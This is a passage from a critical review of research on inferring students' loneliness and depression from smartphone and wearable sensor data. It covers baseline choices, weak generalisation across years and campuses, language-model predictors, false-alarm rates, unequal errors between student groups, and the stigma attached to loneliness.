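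*TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a study of wellbeing at work, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 6, and the researchers tested their sensor-based model on each person's latest days. The model's mean squared error was 0.78, which is 40% lower than the 1.3 from predicting the group average, but only 8% lower than the 0.85 from predicting each person's own average.

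Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, found something similar for mood and stress. They followed 24 students in Colorado for up to a year. The one of their three models that best balanced accuracy and stability used each student's identity as an input. Identity contributed most of that model's predictive power, which means it had mainly learned which students tended to be happy or stressed.

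The right comparison depends on the model's purpose. If a student has never answered a loneliness questionnaire, nobody knows her usual level, so a model that beats the group average would give an adviser new information. But a model that has learned from a student's own answers should predict her loneliness more accurately than repeating those answers would.

### Predicting lonely moments

Two teams tried to predict how lonely students felt at a given moment, which an app would need to do to intervene at the right time. Each team questioned its students repeatedly, so each student's usual answer matters a great deal.

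*Objective monitoring of loneliness levels using smart devices* followed 30 students at the University of California, Irvine, for about eight weeks. The students rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 up to five times a day, and the researchers split the ratings at the median into "lonely" and "not lonely". A model using data from a phone, a smartwatch and a ring was 82% accurate, compared with 81% for the phone alone and 56.5% for the ring alone, which mainly tracked sleep. The ring-only model identified 98.8% of the lonely moments, so it must have labelled nearly every moment as lonely.

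The researchers trained their model on the earlier half of each student's data and all of the other students' data, then tested it on the student's most recent half, so every student in the test was also in the training data. Their description doesn't make clear whether the median was the whole group's or each student's own. If it was the group's, some students would be above it most of the time and others below it, and the model could often be right just by identifying the student. Identifying her would help much less if the median was her own. The researchers did make students harder to identify by measuring each feature relative to the student's own average. They could have settled whether the model was relying on identity by giving each student her most common earlier label and seeing how often that was right.

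The team also tried summing the data over periods from 4 to 48 hours and chose the length that correlated best with the students' answers. The paper does not mention keeping the test half out of this choice, and if the team used that half too, the 82% is somewhat too high. The study excluded students with diagnosed depression or suicidal thoughts, so the result may not hold for the students a counselling service worries about most.

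In *Improving Prediction of Real-Time Loneliness and Companionship Type Using Geosocial Features*, Wu, Barczyk and colleagues (2020) studied a larger group at the University of Texas at Austin. They recruited 1,058 students but could get Bluetooth data only from the 129 with Android phones. Over three weeks, these students answered 7,309 short surveys about how lonely they felt and whom they were with. They reported being not lonely at all in 70.5% of the surveys, "a little bit" lonely in 24.6%, and "quite a bit" or "very much" lonely in only 4.9%.

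The team used Bluetooth and GPS data from the 15 minutes before each survey to compute features such as the familiarity of a nearby device, measured by how often the student's phone had detected it over the whole study. The model's AUC was 0.74, meaning it had a 74% chance of scoring a randomly chosen lonely moment above a randomly chosen moment without loneliness. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The more elaborate features helped a lot, since simpler measures such as a count of nearby devices gave an AUC of 0.54.

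But the model was much worse at telling mild loneliness from stronger loneliness, with an AUC of 0.61. An app could not use it to contact students who were very lonely that evening without also contacting those who were only slightly lonely.

The testing resembled real use in that the team trained on all the days up to a given date and then predicted the next day. The training data again included the students' own earlier answers. The AUC started at about 0.55 and rose to its usual level within five days, while the models for predicting whom a student was with did not improve in this way. The researchers conclude that loneliness varies more from person to person and may need personalized models. The model may instead have been learning which students were usually lonely, and a comparison with each student's own average would have helped to separate the two explanations. The familiarity scores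 also used data from after the moment being predicted. The researchers acknowledge that a new project would first need a warm-up period to collect such data.

### Telling two kinds of loneliness apart

In their 2025 study, Qirtas and colleagues tried to predict whether students were socially lonely, emotionally lonely, both or neither. They used existing data from ten weeks in the spring of 2019, taken from GLOBEM, a public University of Washington dataset. Their best model was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 42.5% for always guessing "both", the largest group.

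In some ways this is the most careful of the five studies. The team reports several baselines, tested the model on students who were not in the training data, and tuned its settings separately from that test. But the 14,350 data points are days, 70 for each of the 205 students, and all of a student's days carry the same label, taken from a single questionnaire the student filled in at the end. So the model had only 205 questionnaire results to learn from, and just 43 of them came from the two groups with only one kind of loneliness. It correctly labelled 59% of the days of the socially lonely students.

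The team also compared these two small groups directly. The emotionally lonely students had their phones unlocked for an average of 496 minutes a day, against 400 minutes for the socially lonely. They moved between places more often, took more steps, came near more Bluetooth devices and slept about 100 minutes less. This makes sense if emotionally lonely students go out but don't feel close to the people they meet. However, the team started from 403 features and the published table lists only those that differed significantly, with no mention of a correction for so many comparisons. In one row, the average for the socially lonely group, 1.504 places a day, lies outside its printed range of 1.67 to 2.53. The differences are worth testing in a larger group, but they come from only 43 students and could easily disappear.

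### What the studies agree on

The studies agree most about which data are useful. Screen use and location ranked near the top in the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Qirtas and colleagues, and the six most influential features in the Irvine study all came from the phone. These rankings show that a model relied on a feature, but not whether lonely students did more or less of what it measured.

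Loneliness was fairly consistently associated with lower mobility. Lonelier students moved about less at Dartmouth, and at Doryab's university they spent less time off campus on weekend evenings. *The relationship between loneliness and depression among college students* (2023) also describes more physical activity as protective. But Ben-Zeev and colleagues, cited by Doryab's team, found that changes in loneliness were related to physical activity but not to movement between places. If the comparison by Qirtas's team holds up, a model that uses low mobility to identify lonely students would tend to miss the emotionally lonely.

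Doryab and colleagues describe one of their results, a rule for students whose loneliness decreased, in two different ways. They describe it as more activity and less sitting, especially in the evening, in their abstract, and as lower phone use and less activity after midnight in their discussion. The rule itself covers midnight to 6 a.m. on weekends and combines short spells of sitting with low step counts during active spells. An app that told Ruth to be more active in the evening would be relying on the description in the abstract.

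Some studies found that lonely students used their phones more, while others found that they used them less at certain hours. Both findings could be true, since a student can use her phone more overall and still use it less on weekend mornings. But a developer would have to know which hours matter, and the studies do not agree on any.

Being near other people is even harder to interpret. In the Texas study, students felt lonely in 35% of the moments when they were alone and in 26% of the moments when they were not. But they spent much more time with others, so 57% of all lonely moments happened with other people around. Loneliness was also more likely when the phone detected more Bluetooth devices. Wu, Barczyk and colleagues suggest that students may feel lonely in busy public places. A system that treats nearby devices as evidence that a student is not lonely would misclassify these moments.

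Haucke, Heinzel and Liu (2025), in *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, found that adults in Germany who used messaging apps more were lonelier, and that the same person tended to be lonelier when using them more. They had expected the opposite, as some earlier studies had found. Their participants had all reported at least occasional loneliness and mild distress before the study, and they took part during the pandemic, when a message often had to replace a visit. Messaging that indicated loneliness in that group could indicate friendship among students in a hall of residence.

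## Tests on new students, years, campuses and countries

The loneliness studies all tested their models on data from the same project as the training data. A university that adopted one of these models would be using it on students who enrolled later, had newer phones and were often on a different campus. Researchers have tested models under such changes mostly for depression, anxiety and mood, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to loneliness.

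### The same university a year later

The most thorough test on students uses GLOBEM, the dataset from which Qirtas and colleagues took their 2019 students. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, followed undergraduates at one American university for ten weeks every spring from 2018 to 2021. The four cohorts had 155, 218, 137 and 195 participants, but only 497 different people because some took part in more than one year. Participants installed a sensing app, wore a Fitbit and answered short weekly surveys, with longer ones before and after the ten weeks.

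The team compared 18 algorithms. Nine came from earlier research on detecting depression, and the other nine were deep-learning methods, most of them designed to improve performance on unfamiliar data. Each model used four weeks of data to predict whether a student's score on a weekly questionnaire about depression and anxiety showed at least mild symptoms. The team calls this task "depression detection" for short.

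Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on students with symptoms and its accuracy on students without them. A model that gives everyone the same label scores 0.5. The table shows three of the stronger models. One searches for combinations of behaviours in particular contexts, Prerna Chikersal and colleagues developed another, and the GLOBEM team developed the third, Reorder.

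| Test data | Context model | Chikersal model | Reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same students, later in the same spring | 0.691 | 0.649 | 0.626 |
| A year left out of the training | 0.502 | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| The other side of the start of the pandemic | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.525 |
| Same students in a different year | 0.494 | 0.545 | 0.573 |

The context model did best within a single spring, but on an unseen year it was no better than giving everyone the same label. No algorithm scored above 0.573 in any test on a different year, and several scored below 0.5. Reorder did best overall, but Xu and colleagues describe even this algorithm as far from ready for practical use.

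The fall from 0.691 to 0.502 has more than one cause. In the single-spring test, the models trained on the first 80% of each student's data and predicted the rest, so they could learn which students usually had symptoms. On a new year, they could use little of that information, and conditions had also changed. The last row of the table helps to separate these two causes, because the models were trained and tested on data from the same students, collected a year or more apart. The best model still reached only 0.573. This is roughly Ruth's situation when she leaves the app running into her second year. However, the test used only returning students, and the small training set may also have lowered the scores.

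The Chikersal model is the most relevant to loneliness because it is the most closely related to the model in the Doryab study. The two teams share several members, and both trained a separate model on each sensor's data and combined the outputs. On data from a year not used in training, the Chikersal model kept less than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Some links between behaviour and depression held in all four years. Students with higher depression scores slept less, unlocked their phones more often at night, moved around less and spent more time at home. But the paper reports only that the strongest of these correlations were above 0.1, and a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation in scores. These links are probably too weak to classify an individual, and the stronger patterns that an algorithm finds in one spring mostly don't recur in other years.

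### Mixed populations and other countries

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* that location data predicted depression substantially worse in a large, demographically mixed sample than in a smaller group of students. The analysis used more than 57 million GPS points, according to Columbia Business School's *GPS accurately tracks your whereabouts*, which warns against relying on such tools before anyone has validated them in the general population.

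The difference may arise because students at one university keep similar hours and go to similar places, so an unusual day stands out more than it would in a population that includes night-shift workers and pensioners. It may also be due to luck, which is more likely to produce an impressive result in a small sample. Either explanation should concern a college with many older students, commuters and parents, since most of the models were built on data from groups of young volunteers at research universities.

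For *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) collected phone data and 329,974 mood reports from 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. Students rated their mood on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. For the simpler of two prediction tasks, the team grouped these ratings into negative and positive, counting neutral as positive.

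The team measured performance by AUC, as the Texas study of lonely moments did. Models tested in a new country, with no training data from the students there, had an average AUC between 0.46 and 0.55, about as good as guessing. Adding some of those students' own data to the training set raised the average to between 0.66 and 0.73. Models trained in the same country, also with some of the students' own data, did much better, ranging from 0.78 to 0.98 on the simpler task.

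Predictions improve when the model has data from the student's country, and also when it has data from the individual student. But the model may mainly have learned from the personal data which students are usually cheerful, as in the Colorado study, so the score of 0.98 is weak evidence that it could detect a student's mood getting worse. A university would also have to spend some time asking its students how they feel before its predictions came close to that score.

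Adding data from more countries did not always help. A single model for all eight countries, again with some personal data, had an AUC of 0.81. A model trained only on the European countries scored higher for European students, but the equivalent model for Asia scored lower. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that daily routines are more alike among students in Italy, Denmark and the UK than among students in China, India and Mongolia.

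### Why the patterns change

The academic calendar is one cause. The Doryab rule that depended on screen habits in particular weeks of 2017 is an extreme case, but less specific features also depend on when exams fall. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) imagine two students who both go out less by day, use their phones late at night and sleep badly. One is becoming depressed, while the other has exams and will soon be back to normal. A model trained on data from a quiet part of the term could easily mistake the second student for the first.

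Events outside the university can change everyone's behaviour at once. In GLOBEM, daily steps fell by nearly half after the pandemic began. By spring 2021 students were travelling about as far as before but still walking much less. A model trained on 2019 data that linked low step counts to loneliness could have flagged much of the student body in 2020.

Xu and colleagues measured how different the four years were by training a simple model to predict which year a day's data came from. After training on 100 students, it was right 91.1% of the time. A similar model, trained on 50 days of data from each of the 705 person-years, matched a day's data to the correct person-year 46.3% of the time, compared with about 1 in 700 for random guessing. The features evidently contain a great deal of information about the year and the person. An algorithm trained on a small sample to detect depression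 can easily learn those patterns instead, and they are of little use with new people in a new year.

Phones and apps also differ in what they record. Adler, Wang and colleagues tried to combine the StudentLife data with data from CrossCheck, a study of people with schizophrenia, in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* (2022). CrossCheck recorded how long a phone was unlocked, while StudentLife recorded when it was locked for an hour or more, so the team had to estimate unlocked time from the gaps between those periods. They left out Bluetooth because the CrossCheck data did not include it, and light because the two apps recorded it in incompatible ways. A university that changes its app, or whose students buy new phones, may have a smaller version of the same problem, because the "screen time" given to the model would then measure something slightly different.

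Location features depend on the layout of the campus. The lonelier students in Doryab's study made only short visits to the houses that hosted most of the social events. Anyone using that feature elsewhere would have to find out where students go for parties, and some colleges have no particular area for them. On a campus where most students commute, spending Saturday evening off campus is normal, so it is almost useless for predicting loneliness.

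Finally, the same behaviour means different things for different people. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) point out in *PULSE*, a study of cancer survivors, that late-night phone use is routine for one person and unusual for another. Measuring each feature against a person's own average helps with some of this, but not when a behaviour goes with better mental health in some people and worse in others. According to NIMH's *Smartphone data may not reliably predict depression risk in diverse groups*, greater mobility generally went with a lower risk of depression, but with a higher risk among people from low-income households.

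In *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025) used heart and skin sensors to monitor 111 students in India during a speech, a group discussion and an interview. The best model had an AUC of 0.82 when it was trained and tested on the same activity. When it was tested on a different activity, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, although the students were the same. These were short laboratory sessions, not weeks of phone data, but the results suggest that a model can fail on a new activity even when the campus and population stay the same.

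### From depression to loneliness

None of these causes is specific to depression. A loneliness model uses the same sensors and much the same features, and is trained on the same kind of volunteers. It might transfer better because its labels come from the 20-item UCLA scale, which is probably less noisy than the four questions that GLOBEM students answered each week.

A stronger reason to expect loneliness models to transfer less well than depression models is that no behaviour is part of the definition of loneliness. Disturbed sleep and reduced activity are symptoms of depression, so a Fitbit can record part of what a depression questionnaire asks about. Whether an evening alone is a sign of loneliness depends on why the student stayed in. The link between behaviour and the loneliness label therefore depends more on circumstances, which change from one campus or year to another. On balance,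 loneliness models are likely to be at least as fragile as depression models, though this is an inference and not a measurement.

Researchers could test how well a loneliness model works in a later year without collecting new data. GLOBEM includes UCLA loneliness scores, so a team could train a model on the 2019 students whom Qirtas and colleagues studied and test it on the 2021 students. A university would learn more from that result than from the 78.5% accuracy that Qirtas and colleagues reached using data from a single spring.

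### Combining datasets

Adler's experiment tested an obvious remedy, training on more varied data. The 48 StudentLife students and 61 CrossCheck patients had answered similar questions about stress and sleep quality. For each person, the team trained one model on everyone else in that person's study and another on everyone else in both studies. They repeated this with 432 combinations of settings so that the comparison would not depend on any one combination.

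Combining the data reduced the typical error in three of the four tests: the patients' sleep, the patients' stress and the students' sleep. It did not help with the students' stress, where only nine students had answered often enough to be included. The result is mildly encouraging, given how little the two groups have in common.

But the combined models did significantly better than predicting the average answer in only 4 to 20% of the settings, depending on the test. For models trained on one study, the figure was 2 to 6%, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Combining datasets made it easier to find a model that beat that baseline, but the lowest errors were similar with and without the extra data.

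Adler and colleagues found that the extra data helped more when they made the training set resemble the person in the test. They also tried choosing training data to match each new person, but this improved only the predictions of the patients' stress. For a university, data from a similar campus are probably more useful than a larger quantity from somewhere very different.

### Language models that describe the data in words

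Two projects from 2026 use large language models to try to get around the problem. Fan's system, TimeSRL, uses a small open model called Qwen3-4B. The model first reads 14 days of sensor data and writes a summary of the student's behaviour, then predicts her score from the summary alone. During training, it gets a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the student's real score, so it learns to write summaries that are useful for predicting. The hope is that a phrase such as "sleep became irregular", unlike a figure such as 412 minutes, means much the same on any campus.

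The team trained TimeSRL on two yearly cohorts from GLOBEM and tested it on a third. The questionnaire gives separate scores for anxiety and depression, each from 0 to 6. TimeSRL's average error was 1.24 points for anxiety and 1.22 for depression, compared with 1.28 and 1.26 for the best earlier methods. Both differences are statistically significant but only 0.04 points. On a second dataset, College Experience, TimeSRL's error was 0.01 points lower for anxiety and the same for depression. The comparison does not include a rule that predicts the same score for everyone, so it is hard to tell how much any of these methods had learned about individual students.

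The cohorts may not have been entirely new to the model either. Fan and colleagues describe them as having no students in common, but the GLOBEM team had invited earlier participants back. If the data still included the returning students, some people appeared in both the training and test sets. The other methods would have had the same advantage, so the ranking of methods could still be right.

A more demanding test was to train on College Experience and predict students' scores in GLOBEM, which used different devices and data-processing software. TimeSRL's error for anxiety rose only from 1.24 to 1.29, still better than the 1.35 of a linear regression trained on GLOBEM itself. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model trained on one study can work on another. For depression, the error rose from 1.22 to 1.43, which is worse than the regression's 1.34. The paper emphasises that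 TimeSRL's error was 55% lower than that of Reorder, whose error was 3.19 in the same test. But the scale runs from 0 to 6, so predicting a 3 for every student would give an error of at most 3, which is also better than Reorder's.

The other system, which Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *OAK-Mind*, has no training phase. It starts with a student's answers to an earlier questionnaire and the sensor data from the two weeks before it. Four copies of a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-5.4) compare those data with data from a later two weeks. Each copy looks at one area (sleep, activity, places visited or phone use) and receives a short summary of research on it. Another copy combines the four reports, and a last one fills in the questionnaire with the answers it predicts the student would give. The system's output is a prediction of whether the student's symptoms have improved, stayed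 the same or worsened.

| Change in | Dataset | OAK-Mind | Best trained model | Always "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | GLOBEM | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Depression | College Experience | 52% | 48% | 40% |
| Anxiety | GLOBEM | 45% | 44% | 42% |
| Anxiety | College Experience | 48% | 47% | 35% |

A system with no training examples did as well as models that had them. This is impressive, but the tests included only 124 students from GLOBEM and 40 from College Experience. On GLOBEM, the system classified about four to 14 more students correctly than always answering "stable" would have. The trained models were also a weak comparison, since some did worse than always answering "stable".

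OAK-Mind has access to each student's first score, which alone helps predict the direction of change. A student who starts at zero cannot improve, and one who starts near the top of the scale will often score lower the next time by chance alone. Comparing OAK-Mind with a rule based only on the first score would have shown how much the sensor data added. Ji and colleagues also included only students with complete data for both two-week periods, and the Doryab study suggests that lonelier students are more likely to have gaps in their data.

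Adapting OAK-Mind to loneliness would take more than changing the questionnaire. Its copies rely on published findings, such as the link between short sleep and anxiety. Findings on how loneliness relates to phone use and nearby Bluetooth devices conflict, and even a language model that reasons better about the data would have to rely on them.

A third project uses the text that teenagers enter on their phones. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) announced that language models can analyse these entries to predict a depressed mood within days, and that they did better than older algorithms. The older algorithms in this field are a low standard, so a comparison with each teenager's own usual mood would be more informative. Text may still be a better source than step counts, because a teenager who writes that nobody has called her all week has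 said something about how she feels. But text is also far more private. The researchers are now developing an app that would use the predictions to nudge teenagers towards more positive patterns of thought.

### Predictions without questionnaires

Systems like these let more people predict students' loneliness. To build an older kind of model for its own campus, a university needed a few hundred students to fill in a questionnaire, which told them that someone was studying their loneliness and gave them a chance to decline. TimeSRL needs no answers from the new campus, and OAK-Mind needs only one earlier score from each student, which a university might already have from a welcome survey or a counselling intake form. A network office, or the company behind a student app, could then produce estimates from its logs without asking students anything more. These estimates would probably be less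 accurate, because card swipes and Wi-Fi records contain much less detail than the phone and Fitbit data in these studies.

The questionnaires also served as a check. Without answers from its own students, an organisation cannot find out how often its estimates are wrong.

### False alarms among 10,000 students

Suppose a university applies the Doryab model to 10,000 students. Assume for now that the model performs as well as it did in the original study, where it correctly classified 76.9% of the lonely students and 83.3% of the others.

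If 1,000 of a university's 10,000 students are lonely, the model flags 769 of them and misses 231. It also flags 1,503 (16.7%) of the 9,000 who are not lonely. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged students who are lonely, is 769 ÷ (769 + 1,503), or 34%, even though the model classifies 83% of all students correctly.

| Share of students who are lonely | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Lonely but missed | Positive predictive value |
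|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 769 | 1,503 | 231 | 34% |
| 25% | 1,923 | 1,253 | 577 | 61% |
| 59% | 4,537 | 685 | 1,363 | 87% |

Every row uses the same model, and only the number of lonely students differs. The last row matches the Doryab sample, in which 59% scored above the cutoff. The first row is closer to the 14.2% of English undergraduates who told Morgan and Gilani that they were often lonely.

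Assuming that the error rates would be the same at another university is optimistic. They come from 39 lonely students and 42 others, so sampling error alone is large. The model could plausibly correctly classify anywhere from 69 to 92% of non-lonely students, which means between about 700 and 2,800 false alarms at a university where 10% are lonely. Choosing the best of 120 combinations probably also made both rates look better than they are. If missing data were as common as in the original study, the university would also get no result for thousands of students.

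The rates would also change with the definition of loneliness. The model was trained to flag anyone who scores above 40, including many students who are only mildly lonely. Suppose the 10,000 students resemble the Doryab sample but the counselling service wants to find the loneliest 1,000. The model would still flag the 5,222 students in the last row of the table. Even if all 1,000 were among them, they would make up only 19% of the list.

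Using a model in a new year or on a new campus could reduce its accuracy more than any of the problems above. In GLOBEM, the best balanced accuracy for predicting depression in an unseen year was 0.547. If a loneliness model did equally well, correctly classifying 54.7% of lonely students and 54.7% of the others, then at a university of 10,000 students where 10% are lonely, it would flag 547 lonely students and 4,077 who are not. About 12% of the flagged students would be lonely, compared with 10% if the university picked names at random.

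## Unequal errors and stigma between groups of students

A model probably misjudges some students more often than others, because two students with equally good friends can leave very different records. The earlier count of false alarms among 10,000 students was calculated as if error rates were the same for everyone. Researchers have looked for unequal error rates mainly in models of depression, so the evidence on loneliness is again indirect.

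### Audits of depression models

In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (2024), Adler, Stamatis and colleagues used data from 650 American adults whose Android phones recorded their location and screen unlocks for 16 weeks. Participants also answered a standard depression questionnaire in six of those weeks. The team trained a model to predict who had clinically significant depression symptoms, using two weeks of phone data. Its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

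The team then checked which people the model ranked wrongly. Healthy unemployed people got a lower risk score than depressed people in other employment groups in only 38% of pairs. Depressed employed people got a higher score than healthy people in the other groups in only 43% of pairs. An adviser who called people starting with the highest risk scores would tend to reach healthy unemployed people before depressed employed people. Among people with family incomes under $20,000, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

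Some of these gaps are less certain than they look. The paper reports a range of 0.43 to 0.50 around the 0.46, but that range reflects only how the result varied when the team reshuffled the same participants between training and test sets. Only 98 participants had incomes that low. If each person's six results were much alike, the standard error would be about 0.06, and the difference between 0.46 and 0.55 could be due to chance.

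The paper's most useful result is its explanation of the errors. Several behaviours were associated with less depression in one group and more in another. In the table, a negative number means people who did more of the behaviour were less likely to be depressed.

| Behaviour | Less depression | More depression |
|---|---|---|
| Using the phone in the morning | Aged 18 to 25 (−0.77) | Aged 65 to 74 (+0.60) |
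| Moving about at regular times of day | Employed (−0.16) | On disability (+0.44) |
| Moving about at regular times of day | Income $60,000 to $99,999 (−0.21) | Income under $20,000 (+0.30) |
| Being in transit | With health insurance (−0.15) | Without health insurance (+0.32) |

A single model trained on everyone generally has to treat regular movement as either a good sign or a bad one. This model treated it as a good sign, which it was for the larger and better-off groups. Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for stressful reasons, such as sorting out government payments. They collected the data between 2019 and 2021, when travelling to work could also expose people to infection, so some of these reversals between groups may not last.

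*Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) tested eight published methods of detecting depression on the GLOBEM student data. It compared errors by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and whether students were in the first generation of their family to attend college. Every method was biased on at least one of these attributes, though the more accurate methods tended to have fewer biases. The main results show which gaps were statistically significant but not how large they were, so it is hard to tell how many students they would affect. The team left out disability because too few participants were disabled.

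Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct one of the better methods, which had missed depression at different rates in first-generation students and other students. Giving the model each student's first-generation status removed the gap, but fairness by gender and sexual orientation seemed to get worse. A university that fixes a gap it has measured could therefore create another without noticing.

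Estimates of the size of such gaps have to come from research on other topics. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* tested a model that predicts when people will lapse into drinking. Its AUC was 0.131 lower for the 20 participants who were non-white or Hispanic than for the 131 others, and 0.043 lower for women than for men. Recruiting more people from minorities might shrink the first gap, but a shortage of women can't explain the second, because the study had 74 women and 77 men.

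Few researchers check for unequal errors or harm between groups. Zhang's team cites a review in which only 5% of sensing studies from 2018 to 2022 investigated harm to people with sensitive attributes, and 90% of those looked only at gender and age. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used machine learning in public health. Thirty did not mention attributes such as race, ethnicity, disability or migration background, and none assessed whether the model made more errors for some groups. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* found that 23 of 42 studies relied on a single centre or a specific dataset, often with participants of similar age, gender and ethnicity.

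*Towards Human-Centered Early Prediction Models for Academic Performance in Real-World Contexts* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used sensor data and questionnaires from the first week of term to predict which students would get low grades. It tested three models for fairness, for how well people could understand them and for how well they worked in another year. No model did well on all three criteria.

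Most of the loneliness studies are too small to test whether a model's errors differ between groups of students. The best Doryab model seems to have classified 81 students. If they had the same ethnic mix as the full sample, accuracy would have to differ by about 19 percentage points between Asian and white students before anyone could rule out chance. The absence of a reported gap in such a study is therefore very weak evidence that the model is equally accurate across groups.

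### Why the same record can mean different things

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses American census data to demonstrate the general problem. If the same inputs go with different outcomes in two groups, and the model's inputs don't include group membership, its predicted probabilities will be wrong for the groups even if they are right on average.

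Suppose 200 students leave almost no trace on campus after five o'clock. 100 are commuters, 10 of whom are lonely, and 100 live in halls, 40 of whom are lonely. A model that can't distinguish the two groups gives everyone a 25% chance of being lonely, which is too high for the commuters and too low for the residents. If the university contacts everyone with a score above 20%, it contacts all 200 students, including 90 commuters who are not lonely. If it raises the threshold to 30%, it contacts nobody and misses all 50 lonely students.

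The direction of the error also depends on the data. A commuter who goes home to her family every afternoon is absent from the campus Wi-Fi logs for the rest of the day, so a system built on those logs may label her lonely. But in the Doryab study, lonelier students spent less time off campus on weekend evenings. A model that has learned this pattern would treat the commuter's evenings off campus as a sign that she is sociable, even if she spent them alone in her bedroom.

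A student who stocks shelves at night unlocks his phone at 3 a.m. and sleeps through the morning. In GLOBEM, more unlocking at night was associated with higher depression scores, so a model trained on those data may assign him a higher risk of depression because he works nights. His phone also detects dozens of Bluetooth devices belonging to colleagues and customers, which a loneliness model might count as company even if he hasn't seen a friend for weeks.

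Dining records are unreliable in a different way. A student who cooks with her housemates never swipes a card for dinner, so the university's data can't distinguish her from someone who skips meals. A Muslim student who fasts stops swiping for lunch during Ramadan, though he may be eating with friends every evening that month. A system that detects sudden changes would flag him every year, along with most other students who fast.

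Passively collected data can be misleading for disabled students. A wristband that counts arm swings may record few steps for someone in a wheelchair. Loneliness studies fairly consistently associate low mobility with loneliness, but a student with chronic fatigue may stay in her room because of her illness and have friends visit her there. The Adler study's results for people on disability suggest that even the direction of a link can differ, and the student audit had too few disabled participants to check this.

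An international student may call her parents on WhatsApp for an hour every night. If the sensing app reads only the phone's ordinary call log, it misses these calls but still records the screen time, much of it after midnight because of the time difference. The lack of logged calls and the late-night phone use both look like signs of loneliness, even though both result from her talking to her parents. She could still be lonely, since her parents are far away, but these data are poor evidence either way.

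A model may detect real distress but mislabel it as loneliness. In *Detecting Perceived Unfair Treatment Among US College Students Using Mobile Sensing*, Ren, Mulukutla and colleagues (2025) studied 201 undergraduates who reported daily whether someone had treated them unfairly. Behaviours that helped identify such experiences included longer screen use, later and shorter sleep, and less movement inside campus buildings. Loneliness models use much the same features. If one of them flagged a student after a racist incident, an adviser might assume she was lonely and suggest that she join a club.

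Missing data can add to these errors. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* notes that gaps in sensor data differ between social and demographic groups. A student with an old phone whose battery dies by mid-afternoon may get a less accurate prediction than her classmates, or none.

Adding data on who commutes, works nights or fasts would give the right probabilities in the example of the 200 students, 10% and 40%, but the university would have to collect more sensitive information, and some groups are too small for a model to learn from. Qirtas, White and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Loneliness Detection Through Behavioral Grouping of Passive Sensing Data*, grouped students by their routines instead and found that models for each group worked better than a general one. This avoids asking about religion or disability and would probably help the night worker, but not the student who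 calls home through WhatsApp, because the sensor never recorded those calls.

### How people judge the lonely

Wrongly labelling a student as lonely does more harm if people think worse of lonely people. In older North American experiments, participants described lonely people as socially inept, poorly adjusted and incompetent. But according to *Exploring the nature and variation of the stigma associated with loneliness* (Barreto, van Breen and colleagues, 2022), the lonely person in these experiments typically also had poor social skills, so participants may have been reacting to those.

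In *Lonely People May Face Less Stigma Than They Think*, Kerr, Stanley and colleagues (2020) studied loneliness separately from social skills. A diverse sample of American adults showed no bias against lonely people, but college students judged them negatively, and more so if they also lacked social competence. The title is reassuring for most adults, but less so for students, who live and study among the group that judged lonely people more harshly.

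Barreto's team used a much larger survey, the BBC Loneliness Experiment. They analysed 45,548 responses, 9,554 of which included all the questions on stigma. Participants rated "a person who is feeling lonely" on 21 pairs of traits, such as relaxed or nervous, and their impressions were slightly positive on average. These impressions did not differ significantly by age, which conflicts with the difference Kerr's work found between students and other adults. But the BBC's participants were 50 years old on average and had chosen to take part in a long survey about loneliness. They also did not rate someone who wasn't lonely, so the survey could have missed a mild bias.

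People were harder on themselves, leaning on average towards feeling ashamed of their own loneliness and hiding it from co-workers. Younger people reported more shame, a stronger wish to hide their loneliness and more stigma in their communities. Lonelier people also reported more of all three, so the loneliest students, whom a university most wants to find, may be the most reluctant to be identified.

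Pamela Qualter, one of the psychologists behind the survey, argued in Quartz's *A compelling argument for why we shouldn’t be ashamed of feeling lonely* that this shame comes from within, not from the outside world. That fits the BBC results but may not fit campus life. If college students do judge lonely people more harshly, a lonely student is partly justified in fearing her classmates' opinion.

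Findings conflict on whether loneliness carries more stigma for men or women. *Loneliness around the world* cites earlier research in which men were more reluctant to admit loneliness and attracted more stigma when they did. In the BBC survey, men perceived 0.15 points more stigma around them on a seven-point scale, but women reported more shame, by 0.13 points. Barreto and colleagues suspect that men reported less shame because they are less willing to express it. Both differences are tiny, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether a man feels no shame or won't admit it.

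Culture made a small difference too. People in collectivist countries, where social ties carry more weight than independence, perceived more stigma in their communities and were more likely to see loneliness as something a person can control. They did not report significantly more shame or a significantly stronger wish to hide loneliness. According to the paper's abstract, young men in individualistic countries blamed loneliness on the lonely person the most, but according to its discussion, older men did. It is clearer that young women were the least inclined to do so.

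According to *Reliability and validity evaluation of the stigma of loneliness scale*, a study of students in China, lonely people may refuse company to avoid being labeled as vulnerable. An invitation that openly targets lonely students could therefore put them off.

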